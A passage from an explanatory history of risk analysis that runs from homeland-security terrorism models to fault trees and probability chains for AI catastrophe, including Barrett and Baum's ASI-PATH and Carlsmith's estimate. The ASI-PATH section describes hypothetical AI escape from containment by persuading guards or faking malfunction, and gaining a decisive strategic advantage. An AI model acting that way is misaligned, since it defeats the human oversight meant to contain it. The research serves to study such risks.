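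Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues returned to the argument in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS. Bennett and his colleagues treated the probability of an attack as an expression of what analysts know, much as Kaplan and Garrick had defined it. On this view, giving route A a probability of 0.8 means that the analysts are fairly confident the terrorists chose A, perhaps long ago, not that the terrorists choose by lottery. Bennett and his colleagues also objected that the alternative models assume attackers who know their own payoffs and maximise them, and they doubted that any single method would be enough.

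This answers the complaint that an event tree treats terrorists as a natural hazard, like the weather. But analysts would still need a new estimate for every defence that officials wanted to compare, because attackers could change their plans in response to each one.

Both sides had a stake in the outcome. DHS complained that Parnell had been presenting his own model at national conferences as the best solution. DHS, for its part, had funded the center that von Winterfeldt directed. After the final report appeared, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

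### Models in which the attackers choose

In his proposal for the committee, Parnell turned the event tree into a decision tree. Wherever the 2006 model gave an attacker's options fixed probabilities, the new model would calculate the expected damage from each option and assume that the attacker picked the one with the highest. Events outside the attacker's control, such as a police raid, would keep their probabilities. Parnell also dropped the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks, which required some of the most doubtful numbers.

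He then developed a defender-attacker-defender model with two West Point colleagues, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley. The government first invests in defences. The attackers see the investments and choose an attack, which may fail or escape detection. The government then responds with whatever it bought earlier. An analyst solves the model backward, first finding the government's best response to each attack, then the attackers' best choice under each set of defences. The analyst then picks the defences under which the attackers' best choice does the least damage. In the example above, that means buying the hospital equipment.

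In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and "may underestimate the risk". Fixed probabilities average over the attacker's options, and an average can never exceed the largest value, so if everything else is equal, they never give a higher risk than assuming the attacker always picks the worst option. This does not show that real attackers behave that way, and the three researchers tested their model only on invented data. They still wanted to use PRA to estimate attackers' capabilities, the vulnerability of targets and the consequences of attacks.

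Brown, Carlyle and Wood, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, proposed a related model based on their studies of how to protect infrastructure such as electrical grids. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* illustrates the model with three possible attacks, each of which would cause 10 units of damage to an undefended country. With a budget of 3, the best available defence reduces the damage to 6, 8 and 7 units respectively. It also allows two kinds of response afterwards. One reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 unit each, and the other reduces the damage from the second attack only, by 2 units.

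| How the government divides its response | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first response | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| All on the second response | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Half on each | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If the government puts everything into one response, the attackers can choose the attack which that response covers less well. An even split leaves the second and third attacks equally damaging, so the attackers gain nothing by switching between them. Brown and colleagues deliberately made the model pessimistic by assuming that the government responds without knowing exactly which attack has occurred.

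Their model also assumes that attackers want to maximise the same harm that the government wants to minimise. The committee defended this assumption by citing a captured al-Qaeda training manual, and noted that terrorists with some other aim would do less damage than the model predicts. The model is therefore safe to use for calculating an upper limit on the harm, but it can be a poor guide to spending, because a government that prepares only for the worst attack may buy an expensive defence against something no group is likely to try.

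### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2002 and 2003, while the government was deciding how to prepare for a smallpox attack, Banks had seen how much this matters in an exercise at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exercise compared four defences against three possibilities: no attack, a minor attack and a major one. Experts supplied ranges for the costs, and a computer drew 100 sets of values from them. The table shows one set, in billions of dollars. The last column gives the costs weighted by Banks's estimates of how likely each kind of attack would be if terrorists knew about the defence.

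| Defence | No attack | Minor attack | Major attack | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile vaccine | 1.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 2.37 |
| Also improve disease surveillance | 2.7 | 5.6 | 15.1 | 2.86 |
| Also vaccinate first responders | 2.7 | 6.2 | 11.6 | 2.85 |
| Vaccinate nearly everyone | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 2.41 |

A government that wants to limit its losses in the worst case should vaccinate nearly everyone, because even a major attack would then cost only $4.4 billion. If it wants the lowest expected cost instead, it should only stockpile vaccine, since Banks put the chance of no attack at 95 per cent even with that minimal defence. Mass vaccination was the best choice under the worst-case rule in 39 of the 100 sets, more than any other option, and stockpiling was the best choice under the expected-cost rule in 99.

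The second result depended heavily on the attack probabilities, which Banks had estimated without help from an intelligence analyst. When he raised the chance of an attack from 5 to 30 per cent for a country with only a stockpile, the expected-cost rule most often favoured vaccinating first responders. The worst-case rule avoids this problem only by ignoring the probabilities.

Adversarial risk analysis calculates the probabilities from a model of the attackers without assuming that they are perfectly informed. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. The method drops standard game theory's usual assumption of common knowledge, which is that both sides know the rules and payoffs, know that the other side knows them, and so on. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and Banks set out the method in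 a 2009 paper.

The defender's analysts model the attackers' decision but treat the attackers' aims and beliefs as uncertain. A computer draws one possible set of aims and beliefs, finds the best attack for a group that holds them, and repeats the process many times. If an attack comes out best in 30 per cent of the runs, it gets a probability of 0.3. The analysts repeat the calculation for each defence and choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

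In the example with two routes, suppose the government halves the deaths from route A and analysts see a 60 per cent chance that the group notices. If it notices, it switches to B, and otherwise it stays with A. The expected number of deaths is (0.4 × 500) + (0.6 × 800) = 680, which is between the 560 from fixed probabilities and the 800 in the worst case. Analysts still have to estimate the 60 per cent, but whether a group has noticed a particular defence is a narrower question than which attack it will choose, and they could revise their answer in light of new intelligence without re-estimating the whole tree.

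### Objections to the formula

The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the simpler formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence was also unreliable. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), he objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, that the terms are ambiguous and subjective, and that its scores cannot show how best to divide a budget.

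The formula can be far off when the chance of success and the number of deaths are correlated. For example, a building might have guards on duty half the time. When they are there, an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success and would kill 100 people if it succeeded, because the guards would help everyone else escape. When they are away, it has a 90 per cent chance and would kill 1,000. The average chance of success is 50 per cent and the average number of deaths is 550, so the formula gives 275 expected deaths per attack. But the expected deaths are 10 with the guards there and 900 with them away, so the correct figure for an attack at a random time is 455. Attackers who wait for the guards to leave would kill 900 on average.

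The budget problem arises because a risk score measures how much danger there is, but not how much of it money can remove. If one site has a risk of 100 that nobody can reduce, and another has a risk of 60 that a new fence would halve, the money should go to the second. An official who simply protects the sites with the highest scores would spend it on the first. Ezell and von Winterfeldt avoided this mistake when they used the formula, because they measured the value of a defence by how much it reduced expected loss.

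Cox then wrote *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) with Gerald Brown, one of the Naval Postgraduate School researchers and a member of the committee. They argued that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give the wrong probabilities, because attackers may have different information. Suppose a guard knows that one of two doors has a broken lock, but not which one. If an intruder picks a door at random, the guard is right to estimate a 50 per cent chance that the intruder gets in. But an intruder who tries both handles first is certain to get in. Brown and Cox recommended defences that perform reasonably well across the different probabilities attackers might act on.

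This objection goes further than the committee's, because even a perfect estimate of what the defender knows would be the wrong number to use against someone who can research the target before attacking. The objection applies less to steps that attackers cannot test in advance. DHS had made a similar point about biological weapons, where attackers may not know which early choices will cause the most harm.

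### The audit of 2012

In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how DHS had used its risk assessments. DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but they had directly informed only 2 of the 12 response plans that the auditors reviewed. This finding supports the committee's 2007 complaint that DHS had never clearly stated what its risk analysis was for. It does not settle the argument about attackers, because planners can ignore an assessment even when its model is good.

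## Risk analysts draw the first models of AI catastrophe, 2007 to 2022

Anthony Barrett is the clearest case of one person bringing the methods of homeland security into work on AI. While DHS and its reviewers argued about how terrorists make choices, he was working on a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. His 2009 dissertation studied terrorist attacks that release chlorine from a tank truck, and which countermeasures would be worth their cost. In 2016 he and Seth Baum completed their fault tree of AI catastrophe.

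### From chlorine trucks to global catastrophes

Barrett and Adams (2011), in *Chlorine Truck Attack Consequences and Mitigation*, simulated the release of 17 tons of chlorine in a generic city. They linked five models. One placed people around the city and predicted what they would do. Three others calculated the initial cloud, its spread through the air and its movement into buildings, and the last estimated deaths from exposure to the gas.

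By 2010 Barrett was working for ABS Consulting in Arlington, Virginia. In *Cost Effectiveness of On-Site Chlorine Generation for Chlorine Truck Attack Prevention*, Barrett (2010) considered having water-treatment plants and other users make their own chlorine or a substitute, so that nobody would need to truck chlorine to them. The median estimate of the cost was $800 million a year nationwide.

The benefit depended on the probability of an attack. Barrett calculated how much that probability would have to fall to justify the cost, rather than estimating the probability. If a country is willing to spend $6.5 million to avert a death, spending $800 million a year has to avert about 123 deaths a year. Barrett found that on-site production could justify its cost if it lowered the yearly probability of an attack by at least 0.03, which implies that an attack would kill about 4,100 people. Officials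 could use the result without knowing the probability, though they still had to judge whether a reduction of three percentage points was plausible. Almost all of the benefit had to come from preventing terrorism, because preventing truck accidents was worth only about $8 million a year.

Barrett also knew about the dispute over attackers who adapt. Barrett's paper cites the National Research Council's 2008 report, Cox's criticism of the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula, and Parnell, Smith and Moxley's model, in which attackers choose the most damaging option.

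The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, began as a conversation between Barrett and Baum at the 2010 annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. They launched it in 2011, according to Baum's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. Barrett was its director of research until he joined DHS as a senior technical adviser at the National Risk Management Center, part of the department's cybersecurity agency. He later became a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, where he works mainly on standards for managing AI risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett*.

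GCRI had other ties to the older field. Its *Risk & Decision Analysis* page lists a 2017 paper by Baum and Barrett in a volume edited by Garrick, who had helped write the usual definition of risk. A 2018 chapter appeared in a book edited by Vicki Bier, one of the seven specialists DHS had consulted about its bioterrorism assessment.

Gary Ackerman, a terrorism researcher who later tested what AI models could contribute to biological attacks, became a senior adviser to GCRI in January 2018. Ackerman (2023) lists more than eleven years at START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland that DHS funded as another of its centers of excellence. In 2020, Ackerman, Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville published a chapter on lessons for AI from other global risks.

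Risk analysts had begun to discuss human extinction a few years before GCRI existed. In 2007 the journal *Risk Analysis* published *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* by Jason Matheny, a health economist who later held senior posts in American intelligence research. According to his Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, he worked at the Center for Biosecurity on the risks of biological weapons and pandemics. In the article, he reported finding almost nothing in economics and social science databases on the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction.

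Matheny argued that prevention could be worthwhile even if extinction was very unlikely. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If avoiding extinction would give 8 billion people another 40 years each, the programme saves an expected 320,000 years of life, at about $3,100 per year. If it would also allow future generations to live 10 trillion years in total, the programme saves another 10 million expected years, and the cost falls below $100 per year.

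Matheny estimated that a system for deflecting asteroids would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) compares this figure with its own estimate for bioweapons, which ranges from ten cents to tens of dollars. Such low figures depend on counting people who have not been born and on small changes in tiny probabilities, which nobody can measure directly.

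### A fault tree of accidental nuclear war

Before working on AI, Barrett and Baum had worked with Kelly Hostetler on inadvertent nuclear war, which could begin if American or Russian leaders mistook a false alarm for a real attack. Their 2013 paper used a fault tree that included both rates, such as the number of serious false alarms per year, and probabilities, such as the chance that leaders respond to an alarm by launching missiles.

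Multiplying a rate by a probability gives a new rate. If there are five serious false alarms a year, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch, the rate of accidental war is λ = 0.005 per year. If such events happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in t years is:

P(at least one war) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Over 50 years this comes to 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Barrett, Baum and Hostetler could base some of theirs on public information about early-warning systems and past near misses. Their problem resembled reactor safety in this respect.

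In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, Barrett and Baum (2017) referred readers to the nuclear war paper for the mathematics of a similar tree for AI. They expected that large parts of the AI tree would have no data.

### The superintelligence model, gate by gate

Barrett and Baum named their model of AI catastrophe ASI-PATH, after artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the model, a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software produces a more intelligent successor, which does the same, in a process called takeoff. The resulting superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough power to achieve complete world domination.

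The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by the superintelligence. Barrett and Baum did not define "major global catastrophe", except to assume for the purposes of the paper that the mere existence of a superintelligence with the power to dominate humanity would not count as one.

The top event occurs only if the AI gains a decisive advantage and then acts unsafely. An AND gate joins these two requirements, and each depends on three conditions joined by another AND gate, so a catastrophe of this kind requires all six conditions.

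| Condition | What would stop it from being true | Interventions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Physical limits, or limits on what humans can build | None |
| Somebody creates a seed AI | No project succeeds | Review boards |
| Containment fails | Limits on takeoff, or restrictions on the finished superintelligence | Review boards, human enhancement, confinement, enforcement by other AIs |
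| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Designers give it safe goals | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | It becomes cooperative as it grows more intelligent | None |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | It decides that causing a catastrophe is against its interests | None |

The interventions are decision nodes, which turn the fault tree into an influence diagram. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from an intervention to each event it might affect, because its effect could differ from one event to another. For example, review boards might easily find a large project that imitates parts of the human brain but have more trouble with an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. Barrett and Baum presented these arrows as examples, so the empty cells in the table do not mean nothing could be done.

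An OR gate makes the second condition easier to meet, because any kind of seed AI is enough. Barrett and Baum listed AI of a new design and "whole brain emulation", a computer simulation of an entire human brain. Emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital description and running the simulation. The new designs include an AI with general human-level ability, one that is weak in most areas but very good at AI research, and one modelled on part of the brain.

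They also added a catch-all branch at each of three levels, for other kinds of seed AI, other new designs and other forms of general AI. These branches have the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category.

Containment includes limits on takeoff and restrictions on a finished superintelligence. Takeoff might be "hard", meaning too fast for people to intervene, or "soft". Either kind could come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. Enhanced humans might keep up with a soft takeoff but not a hard one. A finished superintelligence can be uncontained because nobody restricted it or because it escapes. It might escape by persuading its guards to release it, or by pretending to malfunction so that they disable the restrictions.

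Barrett and Baum were inconsistent about the gate that joins these two layers. They first wrote that containment fails if the limits on takeoff *or* the restrictions on the superintelligence fail. They then restated this as the AI taking off *and* nobody containing the result. Only the second version fits their definition of containment as anything that prevents a decisive advantage, because either layer could prevent one by itself. If each layer has an independent 50 per cent chance of failure, the chance that containment fails is 75 per cent with an OR gate and 25 per cent with an AND gate.

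The fourth condition, the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe, is the most detailed. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof, for instance that a seed AI's goals would stay the same as it improved, before anyone launched it. Others preferred to train its goals with rewards and punishments during takeoff. A catch-all branch covers any other approach.

For each of the three approaches, Barrett and Baum listed five ways to fail:

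- Nobody tries the approach.
- The theory behind it is wrong.
- Programmers implement the theory incorrectly.
- An adversary interferes, such as a rogue member of the team or a rival project.
- Something else goes wrong.

Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so this part of the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 events at the bottom.

The tree treats accidents and deliberate attacks alike, so it shares a weakness of the 2006 bioterrorism model. An AI could adapt to its guards' behaviour, for example by pretending to malfunction in order to escape, so analysts would need a new probability of escape for each form of containment.

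### Gates that could be AND or OR

Barrett and Baum drew a second diagram of the fourth condition, organised by safety measure. They could not decide how to join its branches, so they labelled two of the gates "AND/OR?".

The lower gate joins four possible failures in the design of the seed AI. Its designers may fail to give it goals that will be safe after takeoff, to keep its goals stable, to make it open to training during takeoff, or to include some other necessary safeguard. The gate should be an AND if any one of these measures is enough for safety, because all four would then have to fail. For example, an AI that accepts correction during takeoff might not need safe goals beforehand. But if all four measures are necessary, one failure is enough and the gate should be an OR. Safe goals, for example, would be little help if they changed during takeoff.

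The choice can matter much more than the probabilities. Suppose each measure has an independent 30 per cent chance of failing:

P(design fails, AND gate) = 0.3⁴ = 0.0081

P(design fails, OR gate) = 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.7599

The AND version gives a probability of less than 1 per cent, and the OR version gives 76 per cent. Cutting every failure rate from 30 to 10 per cent would still leave the OR version at 34 per cent, far above the original AND version.

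The upper gate combines the failure of safety measures built in before takeoff with the failure of those taken during it. The later measures may be unnecessary if a seed AI can be safe from the start, but people need both if training during takeoff works only on an AI built to accept it.

Barrett and Baum suggested that a computer could run the model with every combination of gates and assign a probability to each. An analyst who thought AND and OR equally likely for the lower gate would get an average of about 38 per cent, a figure that neither gate alone would give. The labels made clear that researchers disagreed about how the system worked. Reactor engineers seldom had that problem, because they could check the plant's plans to see whether one pump could substitute for another.

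### What the model took from biosecurity and homeland security

When Barrett and Baum introduced fault trees, the homeland security paper they cited was A. J. Cheesebrough's progress report on RAPID, a DHS process for using risk assessments in decisions. They cited it as one of several examples of the technique's use, along with reactors and nuclear war, and did not trace any particular branch to it.

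The review boards have a clearer origin. Barrett and Baum compared them to the US health department's reviews of "dual use research of concern", biological research that could be misused to cause serious harm. Those reviews help the department decide whether to fund a project and what safety procedures it must follow. AI review boards would similarly block dangerous projects, redirect money to safer ones and set rules on publication. Barrett and Baum acknowledged that a board might misjudge a project's danger, lack power in other countries or never learn of a secret project. The analogy is also weaker for an AI company with private investors, because the company may not need the government money that a board could threaten to withdraw.

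In their companion chapter, Barrett and Baum wrote that their ideas for analysing superintelligence resembled their own work on synthetic biology. They cited a 2014 paper by Barrett on emerging threats, hosted on the website of CREATE, the terrorism risk centre that DHS had founded in 2003.

ASI-PATH also received some of its funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Barrett and Baum hoped that others would later assign probabilities to the model's parts and use them to estimate how well each intervention worked.

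### How to put numbers on the tree

The model had no numbers, and each event in it was either true or false. Barrett and Baum thought many of the probabilities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research, but they considered a diagram useful for finding disagreements, warning signs and places to intervene. GCRI says its general policy is to quantify a risk only when there is a rigorous enough basis.

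The companion chapter describes how an analyst might fill in the numbers. One event tree has a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100, each with a probability that the necessary breakthrough happens that year. Barrett and Baum recommended asking AI specialists which steps were necessary, and asking forecasting specialists how much time and money such steps usually took. They also wanted intermediate predictions that people could check before the final event.

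One method they describe for combining experts asks each to express a judgment as y successes in n trials. The combined probability is:

p = (y₁ + y₂ + ... + yₖ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + ... + nₖ)

If one expert's judgment is equivalent to 1 success in 10 trials, and another's to 30 in 40, pooling the trials gives a combined probability of 31 ÷ 50 = 0.62. A simple average of 0.1 and 0.75 would be about 0.43. Pooling gives more weight to the second expert, who claims to have more evidence. Barrett and Baum warned against combining experts who start from different assumptions, because the result hides why they disagree.

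Barrett and Baum also considered how to choose between policies when the stakes were so high. Published values for preventing extinction ranged from $600 trillion to infinity, and either figure could outweigh everything else in a calculation. They therefore suggested setting the avoidance of catastrophe as the goal and looking for the cheapest way to reduce the risk. Safety research might be more cost-effective than a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, they wrote, because a ban would be expensive to enforce and would sacrifice the technology's benefits. Barrett had reasoned the same way about chlorine, but there he could estimate how many people an attack would kill.

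### Two experts who disagree

In 2017 Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used ASI-PATH to examine a published disagreement between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, a more optimistic AI developer. Their paper, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, concentrates on whether humans can evaluate an AI's values, whether they can create an AI with values they would want, and whether an AI could develop such values by itself.

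A simplified example shows how these disagreements affect the whole tree. Two experts agree on a 10 per cent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, it escapes containment and nothing can deter it. The optimist gives a 30 per cent chance that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, and a 40 per cent chance that the AI does not correct its own goals. The pessimist puts these chances at 90 and 95 per cent.

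Optimist: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012

Pessimist: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.0855

The second risk is about seven times the first, although the experts agree on most of the tree. An official who saw only their average, just under 5 per cent, would not learn that they disagree only about the AI's goals, or that research on those goals could settle the dispute.

Baum and his colleagues also found large differences when they put numbers into the model. They then examined confinement, such as keeping an AI disconnected from the world, and found that how strong it should be depended on the balance between the first two questions. Goertzel had argued elsewhere that connecting an AI to the world could sometimes make it safer, so someone who accepts that argument may see stronger confinement as harmful. This was an early example of a risk model helping even when nobody trusted its estimate of the total.

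### A map of the arguments

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project took a broader approach, building on a 2019 diagram in which Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had mapped the main arguments about AI risk. In 2021 the project's leaders began publishing an expanded map that they hoped to turn into a numerical model.

Those leaders were Daniel Eth of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, an American defence research laboratory. Manheim had published research on pandemic risk. The Johns Hopkins laboratory funded the first year and supplied seven members of the original team. Later support came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant programme associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The laboratory's funding and staffing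 connect it to work on AI risk, but they do not show that the team took its method from homeland security.

The MTAIR map shows which beliefs affect other beliefs, unlike a fault tree. An arrow from one question to another means an answer to the first should change someone's estimate of the second, even if neither causes the other. For example, people who think advanced AI will pursue goals may find it more plausible that it will modify itself or design a successor. They may then expect faster progress and a higher chance of catastrophe.

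The inputs on one side of the map include progress in hardware and neuroscience, competition between developers, and comparisons with human evolution. The middle contains questions about how people might build human-level AI, how quickly it would improve, and whether training could give it unintended goals. The map also separates making an AI safe in advance from correcting it after problems appear.

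Two kinds of disaster are on the other side. In one, an AI or a coalition gains a decisive advantage and causes an existential catastrophe. In the other, people gradually lose control without any one system seizing power. ASI-PATH had no branch for the second kind because every route in it passed through a decisive advantage.

When the project introduced its map, the numerical stage was still mostly a plan. The team intended to ask experts for probabilities and let users replace them with their own. A computer would then draw many sets of values from the ranges, as Battelle's computer had done for bioterrorism. The team used Analytica, a commercial program for building decision models, whose user guide Barrett had cited in his chlorine paper. This is weak evidence of a transfer of methods, since analysts use Analytica for many subjects.

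### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one argument for catastrophe into six premises. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and combined these estimates into a probability that all six would be true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
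| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but are still attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended and highly damaging ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

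Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, but a later note raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The original report relied less than ASI-PATH on sudden self-improvement or one system dominating the world. In Carlsmith's scenario, many systems could together take enough power to cause the catastrophe. Carlsmith also thought it highly probable that permanent loss of power would itself be catastrophic, a judgment Barrett and Baum had avoided.

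Carlsmith's calculation is one path through an event tree. He presented it as a version of a "core argument" already common among people worried about AI. There is no documented link from homeland security to this calculation, so it counts as a parallel use of event trees. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, which also funded biosecurity, but a shared funder does not establish that the method came from that field.

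Carlsmith considered 5 per cent a lower bound on the danger from AI systems that seek power, because the catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises was false. For example, a company might build a dangerous system even if the incentives to do so were weak. The estimate also excludes other dangers, such as people deliberately using AI to start a pandemic.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

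Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make almost any conclusion look unlikely. If six premises are each 80 per cent likely, their combined probability is 26 per cent, and with ten premises it is 11 per cent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this error the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Carlsmith addressed it in a footnote.

In a well-known example from American politics, the forecaster Nate Silver in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the following year. One unexpected result does not prove a forecast wrong, but a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown strengths that should raise the estimates for the remaining three.

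People may fail to make that adjustment, and they may also avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, even for steps that would be almost certain once the earlier ones had happened. Small errors in the same direction make a large difference to the result. In Carlsmith's chain, adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the result from 5.1 to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent.

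The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and separately lists a precondition, that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Adding this step at 80 per cent, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the estimate from 5.1 per cent to 4.1. But if power-seeking already requires such awareness, the later probabilities should rise to compensate. An analyst who forgets to raise them can get a lower estimate just by describing the same risk in more detail.

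*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses a long chain of probabilities to argue that AI is unlikely to transform the economy by 2043, and defends the method. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of building chip factories and power plants much faster than today, for instance, is higher than it would be without the preceding breakthroughs. As a test, the paper applies the same framework to 2100 and gets about 41 per cent, which shows that a long chain can produce a substantial probability. A chain of seven steps reaches 41 per cent only if the steps average about 88 per cent, so the method works only if people are willing to give high estimates where the evidence supports them.

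Breaking an argument into steps also corrects the opposite mistake, in which people find a detailed story convincing as a whole without noticing that it depends on several uncertain events. A reader of Carlsmith's table who thinks catastrophe is 50 per cent likely has to say which of the six estimates is too low.

The direction of the error can also depend on whether the analyst breaks survival or disaster into steps. If human survival requires five safeguards to work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working given that the previous ones did, the chance of survival is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and the chance of disaster is 41 per cent. If the safeguards were actually more reliable, and the analyst was just reluctant to assign high probabilities, this estimate of the risk would be too high. A fault tree can include both AND and OR structures. In ASI-PATH, the six AND conditions at the top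 lower the total probability of catastrophe, while the OR gates below several of them add alternative routes to it.

Missing routes are a separate problem, and better conditional estimates cannot solve it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the probability of a permanent existential outcome, E, according to whether a specified AI catastrophe, C, happens first:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

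The second term includes outcomes such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. Leaving it out assumes that it is zero. If Carlsmith's chain has a 5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, and there is a 3 per cent chance of AI catastrophe in the remaining 95 per cent of cases, the total is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.03), or about 7.9 per cent.

The reasoning behind an estimate can also be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) examines this possibility for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If A means that the safety argument is sound and X is the disaster, then:

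P(X) ≥ P(X given not A) × P(not A)

An extremely small risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. The paper considers a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. To meet it, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed has to be below 0.15 per cent.

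Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent is far enough from zero that allowing for a flaw in his argument could raise or lower it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 10 per cent, the overall risk rises to 6 per cent. If the true risk in that case is 1 per cent, the overall risk falls to 4.2 per cent.

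## Probability estimates from experts, from intelligence analysis to AI, 2010 to 2026

Carlsmith chose all six of his probabilities himself, and Barrett and Baum did not assign any. Meanwhile, American intelligence agencies had been funding research on getting more accurate probabilities from people, and some of the researchers later studied the risks of AI.

In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme to improve forecasts by combining many people's judgments. Matheny, who had written the 2007 article on human extinction, championed this kind of research at IARPA and later became the agency's director. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), he traces his interest to a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had followed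 forecasts of world events for 20 years and found that many were not much better than chance.

### The ACE tournament

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran ACE as a tournament instead of picking a method in advance. University-led teams forecast the same events, and IARPA scored them on the same scale. The roughly 500 questions included whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. In an interview with Eaves (2017), Matheny explained that many people had shown IARPA models that "predicted" history when run backwards, so the agency asked them to forecast real events beforehand and then scored the forecasts.

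The teams' forecasts received Brier scores, named after a meteorologist who proposed the measure in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, with p as the probability given to each answer and o as 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other:

Brier score = (p_yes − o_yes)² + (p_no − o_no)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5 every time. Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect worse scores. A person who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect an average score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.6 for claiming to be certain.

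The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won easily. By Tetlock's account, it beat a control group's average by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, after which IARPA stopped funding the other teams.

The project had recruited thousands of volunteers and assigned them at random to different conditions, so it could measure what improved their forecasts. About an hour of training in probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events, improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. People working in teams did better than those working alone. The project also put the top 2 per cent of each year's forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Most of them stayed far ahead the following year, which suggests they had not just been lucky, since lucky scores would have fallen back towards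 the average.

Combining forecasts helped as well. Matheny describes a human judgment as the truth plus random error plus systematic bias. Averaging cancels much of the random error, and it cancels some of the bias if people use different information and ways of thinking. It can't remove a bias that everyone shares. According to Matheny, the average forecast of many superforecasters beat any method that relied on one person, even the best individual in a field.

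Good Judgment gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average towards 0 or 100 per cent. If many people with different evidence each say 70 per cent, somebody who had all of their evidence would probably be more confident than that. One formula for the adjustment is:

Adjusted p = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

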